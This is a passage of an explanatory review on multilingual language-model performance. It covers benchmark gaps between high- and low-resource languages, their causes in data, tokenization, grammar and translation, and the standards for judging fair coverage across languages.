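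Skorobogat and colleagues used 200 texts and eight chains of languages, and labelled each chain high-, medium- or low-resource themselves. The two low-resource chains are Swahili–Arabic–Hausa–Amharic and Portuguese–Quechua–Spanish–Guarani. Each contains languages classed as high-resource in other schemes, so a chain's low score cannot be attributed to any single language.

The evaluation covered 22 set-ups, counting a model with and without thinking as two. On low-resource chains, Gemini-3-Flash ranked first and Qwen3.5-397B second by average score. How far each model's score falls depends heavily on the scoring method.

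| Scoring method | Gemini-3-Flash, high → low | Qwen3.5-397B (thinking), high → low |
|---|---|---|
| Points left after errors | 91.0 → 75.4 | 88.9 → 43.7 |
| Share of texts that pass | 97.0 → 59.2 | 89.5 → 28.0 |
| Judge's overall mark out of 100 | 93.0 → 79.4 | 90.8 → 64.4 |

Gemini-3-Flash loses 14, 16 or 38 points between the same two sets of chains, depending on which of three metrics is used. The pass rate exaggerates small differences near the threshold, since a text that drops from 81 to 79 changes from a pass to a fail. Skorobogat and colleagues present the pass rate first and put the other two metrics in an appendix. The models rank in much the same order on all three, but the choice of metric greatly affects how bad the low-resource results look.

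Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each of the five translations has the same, independent chance of preserving the meaning, a 97% pass rate implies a success rate of 99.4% per step. Gemini-3-Flash's pass rates of 78.5% on the African chain and 40% on the South American chain imply 95.3% and 83% per step. In reality, the steps into Spanish and Portuguese must have gone better than the steps into Quechua and Guarani. Even so, a single translation from English into Swahili is much more likely to succeed than the African chain's pass rate suggests.

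Averaged over all models and chains, 61.5% of texts that test plain logical meaning passed, compared with 30.8% of texts with slang and idioms.

### Translating into a language and out of it

Translation tests can measure understanding and writing separately, because a model has to understand Lao to translate it into English and write Lao to translate from English. *NiuTrans.LMT* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports FLORES scores in both directions for 60 languages. It defines its own tiers by each language's share of CulturaX, a large collection of web text. Languages with more than 1% of the collection are high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% are medium, and the other 29 are low.

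They trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to translate. The scores below come from COMET-22, a program trained to rate a translation by comparing it with the original sentence and a human translation.

| Model and direction | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, from English | 84.6 | 79.7 | 56.8 |
| Before training, into English | 85.9 | 86.1 | 75.4 |
| After training, from English | 89.4 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
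| After training, into English | 88.5 | 89.1 | 86.6 |

Before the extra training, the model scored 28 points lower on the low tier than on the high tier when it wrote the other language, and 10.5 points lower when it only read it. After training, both gaps were below two points.

Translation from English can improve while translation into English gets worse. In a first attempt, Luo and colleagues trained the model on human translations in both directions. Its scores from English into low-resource languages rose by 21 points, but its scores into English fell in all three tiers. The training data repeated the same English sentences as the correct translations for dozens of languages, and the model apparently learned to produce familiar sentences instead of translating the source accurately. In one output, mice that "used to be diabetic" became mice that had never had diabetes. Keeping only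 5% of the into-English examples solved the problem.

I doubt that the gap in translation from English has closed as much as the COMET-22 scores suggest. The trained model's best score from English is 95.5, for Mongolian in its traditional script, well above its 88.7 for French. Model size made almost no difference for traditional Mongolian, where a version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 95.3 and one with 8 billion scored 95.6, but in Amharic the larger version scored 9 points higher. The most likely explanation is that COMET-22 doesn't distinguish good traditional Mongolian from bad. The Tibetan scores also look suspicious, at 92.8 from English and only 72.9 into English.

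The results for translation into English are more trustworthy because every output is in a language that the scoring program handles well. BLEU, an older score based on shared word sequences, also supports them, with 38.0 for the high tier, 40.1 for the medium tier and 34.8 for the low tier. Differences in how languages build words can't distort this comparison, because all the outputs are in English.

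Another reason for caution is that the training data included sentences from FLORES, though not the ones in the test. The gap was still small on WMT24++, which uses different texts. The trained model scored 83.1 from English into high-resource languages and 80.5 into low-resource ones, but WMT24++ included only eight of the low-resource languages.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests may understate the gap between resource tiers for people who want the model to write. Comparing published gaps can't show whether they do, because a 10-point gap in accuracy isn't equivalent to a 10-point gap on the round-trip scale.

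The translation results are the best evidence that the gap between tiers is larger for writing than for reading. Both directions use the same sentences, and before training the gap was about two and a half times as large for writing. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, losing about 21 points when writing and 8 when reading. However, both models are small, and neither had yet been trained specifically for translation.

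Song and colleagues' reading game reuses Belebele's passages and questions but is harder. The best scores fall from about 95% on Belebele to about 80% in the game, and scores are more spread out. Difficulty with writing doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least in English and Korean. In a sample of GPT-4o's conversations in those two languages, most of the failures came from the copy of the model that had the passage and gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and fewer came from the copy that wrote the questions.

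Ojewale and colleagues found much larger gaps among English, French and Spanish on instruction following than on multiple-choice tests. When they included Yoruba, however, the gap tended to be smaller on instruction following than on Belebele, a multiple-choice test. The models fail in Yoruba on both tests, but most score lower in English on instruction following, which narrows the gap.

Models therefore seem to do worse at writing than at recognising answers mostly in languages they have only partly learned. In these languages, a model can recognise the right answer but makes mistakes when it has to write one. In languages it has barely learned, it does badly at both.

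Skorobogat and colleagues make the stronger claim that multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks hardly measure language ability. They compared six versions of openly available models, three with thinking and three without. Thinking raised the models' scores on INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions, but often did not improve their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare answers and vote for the better one. The rank correlation with LMArena ratings was −0.26 for INCLUDE scores and 0.94 for round-trip translation scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they sorted one model's INCLUDE errors by type, more than 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese were factual errors rather than misunderstandings of the question.

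The researchers acknowledge that a correlation over six models is fragile. The ratings cover only seven languages, all well resourced, including Chinese and Spanish, so they can't show that round-trip scores match the ratings that speakers of Hausa or Guarani would give.

This criticism is more serious for some uses of multiple-choice tests than for others. If one model beats another on INCLUDE, the higher score may well just reflect more factual knowledge. But a comparison between English and another language on a translated test changes only the language. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.5% in English and 58.6% in Wolof with the same knowledge of chemistry, so something about the language must explain the loss, whether the model's command of Wolof or the quality of the translation.

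It is still uncertain whether the strongest models lose more in low-resource languages when they write text than when they choose answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low-tier average on Global-MMLU was 4.0 points below its English score, while Gemini-3-Flash's pass rate was 18.5 points lower on the African translation chain than on the high-resource chains. Per translation step, however, the success rate falls only from 99.4% to 95.3%, or about 4 points. The calculation is rough and the two results come from different models, but most of the 18.5-point gap could come from the length of the chain. The per-step difference may still matter, since by this estimate a step fails about eight times as often in the African chain.

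### Strong models and small ones

Small models generally have larger gaps between languages than the most capable ones. Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the English score rose steadily with model size, from 59.2% to 71.8%. In Zulu, the three smaller models scored 9.0%, 1.6% and 7.4%, all below the 10% expected from guessing, and the largest scored 17.9%.

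This doesn't show that the strongest models are closing the gap faster, because measuring change over time requires comparing an older and a newer model on the same test. Skorobogat and colleagues tested several such pairs of openly available models. The table gives the points left after errors for four of these pairs.

| Older → newer model | High-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
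|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 79.8 → 87.6 | 16.8 → 74.8 | 1.0 → 3.5 |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 (thinking) | 87.1 → 88.5 | 18.4 → 49.1 | −24.7 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B → Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 84.1 → 88.9 | −35.8 → 58.5 | −8.4 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-30B → Qwen3.5-35B (without thinking) | 61.0 → 74.7 | −12.7 → −11.4 | −8.9 → −3.2 |

In three of the pairs, the newer model improved greatly on the African chain, but the two smaller Qwen models barely differ there. The Gemma comparison is the most informative because the newer model is only slightly larger than the older one. The older Gemma was useless on the African chain, while the newer one came within 10 points of Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 84.4. On the South American chain, the newer Gemma scored barely higher than the older one.

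Size alone doesn't determine how well a model does in low-resource languages, and a small model can do well in them if its developer aims for that. Qwen3.5-35B has slightly more parameters than Gemma-4-31B and scores 80.8 on the high-resource chains, but only 13.8 on the African chain, even with thinking. In translation from English into low-resource languages, the 4-billion-parameter model that Luo and colleagues trained outscored NLLB-54B, an older translation system more than ten times its size, by 2.4 points.

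The round-trip study includes only one of the strongest commercial models, Gemini-3-Flash, and none of its predecessors, so it can't be used to compare older and newer versions of these models. They have clearly improved a lot on multiple-choice tests, where Claude Opus 4.8's score for the low-resource tier is only 5.5 points below its English score. Their lead over open models on low-resource languages is well established, but it is unclear whether that lead is growing. The round-trip results are from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

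### Differences within the low tier

The low-tier averages for MMLU-ProX combine two very different sets of languages.

| Model | Telugu, Marathi and Nepali | Swahili, Zulu, Wolof and Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.7 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 78.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 56.3 | 33.7 |
| Phi4-14B | 34.4 | 19.5 |

Qwen3-235B does about as well in the three South Asian languages (Telugu, Marathi and Nepali) as in the high tier, where it averages 78.9%. It scores 27 points lower in the four African languages. This gap within the low tier is larger than the 16-point gap between the high and low tiers. The 2020 classes would suggest the opposite order, since the ranking that Xuan and colleagues take from them puts all three South Asian languages below the four African ones.

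Scores vary among the African languages, even within the same resource class. Qwen3-235B scored 70.8% in Swahili and 36.9% in Wolof, which are both in class 2. Scores also vary within the medium tier, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.3% in Indonesian and 66.6% in Bengali.

Other tests show the same split. In the games of Song and colleagues, the five lowest-scoring of the ten low-resource languages were Amharic, Yoruba, Igbo, Somali and Hausa, and Anthropic's lowest scores were also in African languages. But models don't always do worst in African languages. Gemma-4-31B scored 74.8 on the African round-trip chain and 3.5 on the one with Quechua and Guarani, although both chains have the same label.

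Low tiers also differ in how many African languages they include.

| Source of the scores | Languages in the low tier | African languages among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 9 |
| Song and colleagues | 10 | 6 |
| Xuan and colleagues, with classes merged | 7 | 4 |
| Luo and colleagues | 29 | 2 |

The translation model that almost closed the gap has by far the smallest share of African languages in its low tier. That tier includes Hebrew, Croatian and Malay, and its only African languages are Amharic and Swahili. The tier's average doesn't cover Igbo, Wolof or Zulu, so speakers of those languages can't use it to judge how well the model would translate for them.

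## Whether scarce data explains the gap

Low-resource languages have less text, which may explain why models score lower in them, but a table of scores by tier can't prove it. Part of the gap could come from the test itself or from script and grammar, which often differ from those of English in low-resource languages. To isolate the effect of scarce text, researchers have to vary the amount of text and keep everything else the same.

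### Translation and cultural content in the test

Most of the low-tier languages in Global-MMLU have only machine translations, so bad translations may be lowering their scores. Singh and colleagues tested models on human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba, one language from each tier.

In French, models generally scored higher on the human translation. In Korean, the difference was smaller for some models. In Yoruba, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the machine translation, and two other models did somewhat better.

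If Yoruba is typical, machine translation makes the low tier's gap look smaller than it is. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models learned their Yoruba mainly from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. Machine translation may also stay closer to the English wording, which would help a model that works best in English. But Yoruba is only one language, and a garbled question in Igbo or Shona would presumably lower a model's score.

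Aya Expanse 32B did about equally well on both Yoruba versions. Singh and colleagues credit its strong support for low-resource languages, but Yoruba isn't among the 23 languages the model supports, so it may do badly on both versions.

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally neutral and the culturally sensitive questions, and compared each ranking with the one for all the annotated questions. They report average shifts of 3.7 positions for the neutral questions and 7.3 for the sensitive ones. Each figure adds up the movements of all 14 models in a language, so the average model moved by about a quarter of a place on the neutral questions and half a place on the sensitive ones.

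Some of that difference comes from the size and subject mix of the two sets rather than from culture. The neutral set has 2,058 questions and the sensitive set 792, so the neutral questions largely determine the ranking that both sets are compared with. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and poor at algebra would move up on the sensitive questions for that reason alone.

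Cultural content doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between tiers either. On the culturally sensitive questions, rankings shifted more in high-resource languages (9.1 positions in total) than in low-resource ones (7.9), and low-resource languages also had lower scores on the culturally neutral questions. A question about the US Constitution is a poor test of what an Igbo speaker needs to know, but its subject is the same in English and Igbo, so the subject alone doesn't explain a lower score in Igbo.

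### Bytes and tokens

Computers store text as bytes, and some scripts need more of them than others. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, a reader may see a single unit where the computer stores a consonant and several marks, each taking three bytes. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how these differences affect models.

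Researchers measure the difference with the *byte premium*:

byte premium = bytes needed in the language / bytes needed for the same content in English

Khmer has a byte premium of 3.91, so a gigabyte of Khmer text has about as much content as 256 megabytes of English. Sorting languages by megabytes of web text, as Adelani's rule does, overstates how much a model can learn from Khmer text.

A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can add to the disadvantage. A common method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. Frequent English words become single tokens, while words from a language with little text in the training data stay in pieces, sometimes smaller than a character. The same content then takes more tokens, so the model learns less from each training token and can process less text at once.

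Scarce data partly causes poor splitting, since the vocabulary depends on the text used to build it. But a developer can improve the splitting without collecting more text by giving neglected languages more of the vocabulary.

Inconsistent spelling has a similar effect. Arabic writers usually leave out short vowels but sometimes include them, and many South Asian languages are written in both their own script and Latin letters. The same word then appears in several forms, so the model has fewer examples of each. Shani and colleagues also cite evidence that converting a low-resource language into a script the model already handles well can improve results.

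### Grammar

Languages also differ in how they build words. Turkish is *agglutinative*, meaning it adds a separate ending for each piece of grammar, such as one for the plural and another for the object of a verb. A single Turkish root can have millions of forms, most of them rare. *Fusional* languages, which linguists say include English, tend to pack several pieces of grammar into one ending and have fewer forms. A model might therefore need more text to learn Turkish than to learn a fusional language.

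Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, tried to separate the effect of grammar from the effect of data. They started with 1,989 small monolingual models in 252 languages, which Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) had trained for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*. The training sets had the same numbers of tokens in every language. Models for agglutinative languages still had higher *perplexity* than models for fusional ones, meaning they predicted real text less well.

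Arnett and Bergen then tested possible reasons. One was that the software splits words in the wrong places, such as "boo" and "ks" instead of "book" and "s". In a sample of 22 languages, it split words at the right boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), so this can't be the cause. Agglutinative text also needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens didn't predict perplexity. How evenly a text uses the vocabulary explained about 3% of the variance in perplexity, compared with 10% for the type of grammar.

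Finally, Arnett and Bergen tested a newer set of single-language models from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024). The amount of training text for these models was adjusted for the byte premium, so each language had roughly the same amount of content. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that no language is harder for a model because of its type of grammar, and that differences in the amount of data explain the gap.

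The evidence doesn't quite support that. An 11-point difference remains, and its lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that it is due to chance. The Goldfish models also have a larger vocabulary and up to 125 million parameters, compared with 29.5 million in the earlier models. The earlier models had already trained on equal numbers of tokens. If agglutinative text needs only 3.5% more tokens, those models can't have been short of much content, so something besides the byte premium probably helped close the gap.

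Even so, grammar looks like a small cause. Shani and colleagues reach the same view after reviewing a much larger body of work. They find that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how they split, encode and sample the text, and that basic word order doesn't reliably predict difficulty. However, their review doesn't show that scarce text causes the rest of the gap, and a badly designed vocabulary can hold back even a language with plenty of text.

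### Training with less text on purpose

The clearest evidence on data comes from experiments in which researchers control how much text a model gets. Chang and colleagues trained their 2023 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens, when a language had enough text. All 252 languages had a million tokens, but only 28 had a billion. Performance rose with the amount of text and gradually levelled off. The shape of the curve varied considerably between languages, so a given amount of text doesn't improve performance equally in all of them.

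They also trained 8,454 models, each on a mixture of one main language and ten others, and calculated how much extra text in the main language would have had the same effect as adding the others. When the main language had only a million tokens, adding other languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text in the main language. The benefit depended mostly on how similar the added languages were to the main language in grammar, and only slightly on shared vocabulary.

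Languages with a billion tokens of their own did worse when models were also trained on other languages. Adding another billion tokens from similar languages hurt performance about as much as removing 63% of the original text, probably because the models, with at most 45 million parameters, were too small to learn from so much data. Current models are thousands of times larger, so neither the 33% nor the 63% figure should be applied to them directly.

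Sedova and colleagues used larger models (1.3 billion parameters) and tested them on question answering. They took languages with plenty of text and cut the text for each to about 350 million tokens. For three of these languages, they could also train a comparison model on ample text in that language. Within each row of the table, the script, grammar and test questions are the same. The scores are average accuracy over six or seven tests.

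| Language | Ample text | Scarce text | Scarce text plus English | Share of the loss made up by English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 45.3 | 35.7 | 43.5 | 81% |
| French | 47.9 | 36.7 | 44.5 | 70% |
| Chinese | 50.3 | 42.3 | 47.8 | 69% |

Scarce text lowered these models' scores by 8 to 11 points, and no property of the languages can explain that drop. The argument from the tier table is right to that extent. But English text made up for most of the drop, leaving a loss of about 2 to 3 points. The smaller figure is more relevant to the models people use, because they are all trained on plenty of English.

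English text made up for scarce German text better on factual knowledge than on fluency. On easy science questions, the model trained on little German and plenty of English scored 38.0%, slightly above the 37.2% of the model trained on ample German. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the model with little German scored 37.9%, while the one with ample German scored 41.9%. In French and Chinese, English text didn't fully make up for the missing text on either test.

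English helped much less in some other languages. Hindi, also cut to about 350 million tokens, gained half a point. Among languages that are actually short of text, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points, while Amharic lost 2.6. Few tests exist in these languages and some are tiny, so the individual changes may be noise. If the pattern is real, the same shortage of text does more harm in Amharic than in German, because less carries over from English.

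Sedova and colleagues suggest that Amharic's script and its distance from English may be responsible. Script can't be the whole reason, since Chinese gained 5.5 points.

### Text that developers leave out

The amount of text that exists in a language is different from the amount a developer uses. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) tested six openly available models on translating single words to and from English. Its word lists came from existing dictionaries and covered 2,746 languages, far more than any test of whole sentences.

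Chang and Bafna plotted the scores against the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough measure of available data because bots wrote many of the articles. The relationship was roughly logarithmic. Most low-resource languages scored poorly, and scores rose strongly with the number of articles among mid-resource languages but only slightly among the best-resourced.

They then trained a decision tree to predict the scores from facts about the model and the language, and measured how much it relied on each fact. These are the main results, leaving out the model's identity as a factor. Higher numbers mean more reliance.

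| Fact | Importance |
|---|---|
| Whether the model translates out of English or into it | 0.26 |
| Whether the model officially supports the language | 0.24 |
| Number of Wikipedia articles | 0.19 |
| Whether the language is Indo-European | 0.05 |
| Whether it uses the Latin script | 0.03 |

Official support for a language mattered at least as much as the size of its Wikipedia, and both mattered much more than language family or script. This ranking is approximate. The importance values varied a lot between tasks, and developers tend to support languages with large Wikipedias, so the tree can attribute the effect of one factor to the other.

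Developers of some older multilingual models chose training data that was far out of proportion to the number of people who speak each language. Chang and colleagues point out in their Goldfish paper that XGLM, a 2022 model, was trained on over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. BLOOM, from the same year, had 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language of Ghana with 8 million native speakers, in a training set of 1.61 million megabytes.

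For 106 such languages, Chang and colleagues collected more text than FineWeb2 contains, partly by looking for sources in each language rather than relying on software to identify the language of web pages. They trained their Goldfish models on this text, using at most the equivalent of a gigabyte of English for each language.

In 98 of 204 languages, these small models predicted text better than all four large multilingual models in the comparison, although the large models had more than ten times as many parameters. Even a simple program that guesses each token from the one before it, using the same collected text, did better than BLOOM in 20 of BLOOM's 46 languages. The way BLOOM's developers built it, not a shortage of text, caused its poor results in those languages.

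A collection of that size is not enough for every task. On a test of grammar in 74 languages, where guessing scores 50%, the Goldfish models averaged 78.8%. Google's Gemma 3, a newer multilingual model with a billion parameters, scored 78.0%. On the Belebele reading test, Goldfish averaged 28.2%, barely above chance, and the best of the other small models scored only 29.0%. The English Goldfish trained on 100 megabytes of text wrote a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense: "Goldfish are a great way to get your fish in the wild."

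A model can therefore learn much of a language's grammar from a few hundred megabytes of text. To understand a passage, it must be larger and train on far more text, and for most languages the additional text has to come from other languages.

### Thinking in English

When a model gets a question wrong in Telugu, it may lack the information needed to answer, or it may have the information but handle Telugu poorly. Having the model work in English helps to tell these apart.

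Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, studied openly available models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such models mostly reason in English, whatever the language of the question. Saji and colleagues gave them instructions and opening words that made them reason in the question's language, and compared the results on 250 maths problems and 198 expert-level science questions.

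Models generally answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English. The advantage was larger for low-resource languages, and larger on science questions than on maths. One of the models also divided problems into steps, checked its work and abandoned failed approaches more often when it reasoned in English. So part of the gap in Telugu comes from a lack of practice at solving problems in Telugu, rather than a lack of knowledge of chemistry.

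To reason in English about a question in another language, a model must first understand the question. Saji and colleagues used another model to identify wrong answers that came from mistranslating the question. In maths, mistranslation caused 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. For the science questions, the figures were 44% and 33%. This makes sense because a model that finds the maths easy will fail mostly when it misreads the problem, whereas expert science is hard even when the model understands the question.

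*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) also traces most of the gap to failures to understand the question. These failures often leave recognisable signs in a model's written reasoning. Using software to detect the signs and translate only the affected questions narrowed the gap.

In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026), Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues had the same model translate a question into English, answer it in English, and translate the answer back. They used ten tests covering 285 languages, including 114 low-resource ones. In most combinations of model and test, this worked better than asking the question directly in the original language. The model could evidently translate the question and answer it in English, but did worse when it had to do everything in the original language.

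But errors in the first translation were common. Mazumder and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini check whether the English question kept the meaning of the original. The last column of the table combines four of their error types, including swapping one object for another, dropping a "not" and inventing content.

| Model | Faithful | Formatting or missing text | Changed or invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
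| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Translating the answer back can also introduce errors. One Malay question asks which food people usually eat first when they break their fast during Ramadan. The English answer was "dates", which the model translated into the Malay word for a calendar date. When Mazumder and colleagues showed the model the original question again at that step, it chose the word for the fruit.

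Showing the earlier steps again in this way improved the two weaker models' results in all three tiers. Some of the loss therefore comes from passing a question through English, and would occur even in a language with abundant text.

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models probably misread far fewer questions. The results still help explain why extra thinking apparently raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score about four times as much in the low tier as in English. If a model thinks mostly in English, more thinking gives it more chances to work out what an Igbo question means and use information it already has.

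### How much the tier predicts

Xuan and colleagues report MMLU-ProX scores that can be used to estimate how well a language's tier predicts a model's score in that language. To measure how much Qwen3-235B's scores vary between the 28 languages other than English, one can sum the squared differences between its score in each language and its overall average.

Differences between the tier averages contribute about 1,370 to this total, and differences between languages within the low tier contribute at least 1,890. So the tier accounts for at most 42% of the variation between languages. The true share must be lower, because this calculation leaves out all the variation within the high and medium tiers. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives at most 59%.

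The six classes of 2020 wouldn't predict Qwen3-235B's performance any better than the three tiers do. Within the low tier, the model did much better in the three South Asian languages than in the four African ones, although the six classes rank the African languages higher.

The amount of data may still explain some of the score differences that resource class fails to predict. Swahili and Wolof are in the same class, but CC100-XL has about a hundred times as much Swahili text, and Qwen3-235B scored nearly twice as high in Swahili. A newer and more direct count of text would probably predict these scores better than the class does.

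The amount of text available in a language cannot explain why two models perform differently in it. Qwen3-235B scored 4.5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 in the three South Asian languages but 13.6 points lower in the four African ones. Both developers could draw on the same public web. The differences must come from what text they collected, how much of each language they used and how they trained the models, none of which a resource class measures.

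## Fair coverage of languages

All the scores so far are for tested languages. They don't measure *coverage*, meaning which languages a benchmark includes or a model supports at all. If a model scored 90% in all 42 languages of Global-MMLU but was useless in the thousands of other languages that people speak, its tier table would not show that failure.

### What a tier table covers

The "low-resource" row in Anthropic's table is an average over 12 languages, though its label seems to describe low-resource languages in general. The 2020 list has 2,432 languages in classes 0 to 2. Smaller tests cover even fewer. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning in nine languages, has four from class 5 and five from classes 1 and 2 (Amharic, Igbo, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba). All five are African, so a low average over them is no evidence about Nepali or Quechua.

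Developers also decide which languages a model officially supports, and few support as many as researchers test. Singh and colleagues tested 14 models on Global-MMLU, but no developer claimed that its model supported all 42 languages. Llama 3.1 officially supported 8, Command R 10 and Mistral Nemo 11, while the developers of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 hadn't published a list. Igbo isn't one of Llama 3.1's supported languages, so a low Igbo score reflects limited language coverage as much as poor performance.

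People also use models in languages that the developers don't officially support. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) point out that Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, but multilingual users rely heavily on its models. The researchers work at Cohere, which also sells multilingual models. They want developers to publish which languages their models support and how well the models perform in each.

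Ranathunga and de Silva checked the coverage of several products in late 2021. The table gives the number of languages covered in each class of their 2022 list, calculated from their percentages.

| Class | Languages | Google Translate | Facebook's interface | XLM-R or mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,134 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 130 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 97 | 44 | 58 | 43 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 30 |
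| 4 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In 2021, Google Translate covered nearly every language in classes 3 to 5, almost half of class 2, and almost none of classes 0 and 1. Google has since more than doubled its list, and Meta's translation system supports over 1,600 languages, so the figures for classes 0 and 1 would be higher today. But the main problem for speakers of a class 0 language in 2021 was that these products didn't include their language, a gap that accuracy scores can't measure.

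### Class 0 in Global-MMLU

Singh and colleagues give a tier but not a class for each of their 42 languages. Any class 0 language must be among the 13 they call low-resource. Of these, Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba are in class 2 on the 2020 list, and Igbo, Malagasy, Nepali, Somali and Telugu in class 1, according to the language tables in *OpenBibleTTS*, *MGSM-Pro* and Adelani's work on African languages. Kyrgyz, Chichewa and Shona are very probably above class 0 too, because Google Translate already supported them in 2021 and Ranathunga and de Silva found no class 0 language among those it supported.

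That leaves Sinhala. Global-MMLU therefore seems to have one of the 2,191 languages in class 0, or less than 0.05% of them.

*Sinhala Encoder-only Language Models and Evaluation* (Ranasinghe, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 17 million people in Sri Lanka speak Sinhala. One version of the class table by Joshi and colleagues lists 1.0 billion speakers in class 0, and another lists 1.2 billion. Sinhala speakers are about 1.7% of the first figure and 1.4% of the second.

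Even this one language is in class 0 by mistake, because the 2020 list has it under two names. On the 2022 list with Hugging Face added, Global-MMLU has no class 0 language at all. (Such mistakes also inflate the billion speakers, since people who speak wrongly classified languages such as Slovene count toward it.)

Sinhala is also a poor stand-in for languages with virtually no data, such as Warlpiri, so a good Sinhala score is no evidence of how well a model handles Warlpiri. Ranasinghe and colleagues gathered over 1.5 billion words of Sinhala from six existing collections, about twice as much as the HPLT web collection has for Swahili, which is in class 2.

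*SIB-200* (2023), one of the broader benchmarks, tests whether a model can identify the topic of a text in more than 200 languages and dialects, including Kamba, a class 0 language of Kenya. But Singh and colleagues cite research finding that only about half of the world's languages have a written form, so translated exams cannot cover the rest. A fair test of those languages would have to use speech.

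### Four standards of fairness

Suppose two models have the same average score over four languages. Languages A and B have plenty of text, while C and D have little. B and C have the same number of speakers, as Korean and Telugu roughly do. The numbers are invented.

| Language | Speakers | Text | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | Plenty | 70 | 90 |
| B | 100 million | Plenty | 70 | 90 |
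| C | 100 million | Little | 70 | 60 |
| D | 10 million | Little | 70 | 40 |
| Average | | | 70 | 70 |

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, study how to choose between models like these. The choice is easy if one model is at least as good as the other in every language, but that is rare. Otherwise, researchers usually compare plain averages, and Choudhury and Deshpande found no paper that formally justified this. Using a plain average implies a view about fairness, that every language counts equally and a point gained in one makes up for a point lost in another. Here the plain average gives no reason to prefer either model.

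One alternative is to require **equal scores**. The even model meets this standard, and the uneven one misses it by 50 points. But a model scoring 40 in all four languages would also meet it. Choudhury and Deshpande consider equal accuracy a desirable long-term goal, but warn that insisting on it now could lead developers to choose a model with lower accuracy overall, because languages have such unequal amounts of training data.

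They prefer the **best result for the worst-off language**, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this rule, the best model is the one whose lowest score is highest. The even model wins because its lowest score is 70, compared with 40 for the other model.

There are two arguments for choosing the model with the highest minimum score across languages. The first starts from the principle that narrowing the gap between two languages is an improvement if the scores in all the others stay the same. This principle leads to the rule when combined with some technical conditions and the requirement never to reject a model that is better in every language. The second argument applies when a developer can't predict how much each language will matter after release. A very cautious developer who cares only about total benefit would then prepare for the least favourable case, in which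 everyone uses the model in its worst language, and the model with the highest minimum score does best in that case.

The first argument assumes a lot. Under the principle as Choudhury and Deshpande define it, scores of 42 and 41 are better than scores of 90 and 40, because the gap is smaller and the lower score is one point higher. Few speakers of either language would call that an improvement overall. The rule also becomes less useful as coverage grows. In a test of all the world's languages, every current model would presumably be unable to do anything in at least one language, so all models would have the same minimum score and the rule couldn't be used to choose between them.

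Both of these standards treat a language with 10 million speakers like one with a billion. A **speaker-weighted benefit** takes the number of people into account. Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig proposed a formula for it in 2022, which Song, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *GlobalBench*, set out as follows. The *utility* of a model in a language is its score divided by the best possible score, which is usually human performance. Each language then gets a weight based on its number of speakers, *n*:

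weight = *n*^τ / (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

overall benefit = sum over all languages of (weight × utility)

The exponent τ (tau) controls how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight in the average. With τ = 0, every language has the same weight, and the result is a plain average. With τ = 1, every speaker has the same weight. With τ = 0.4, a language with 100 times as many speakers as another has about 6.3 times its weight.

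If the best possible score is 100, the two models compare like this, with benefit in per cent.

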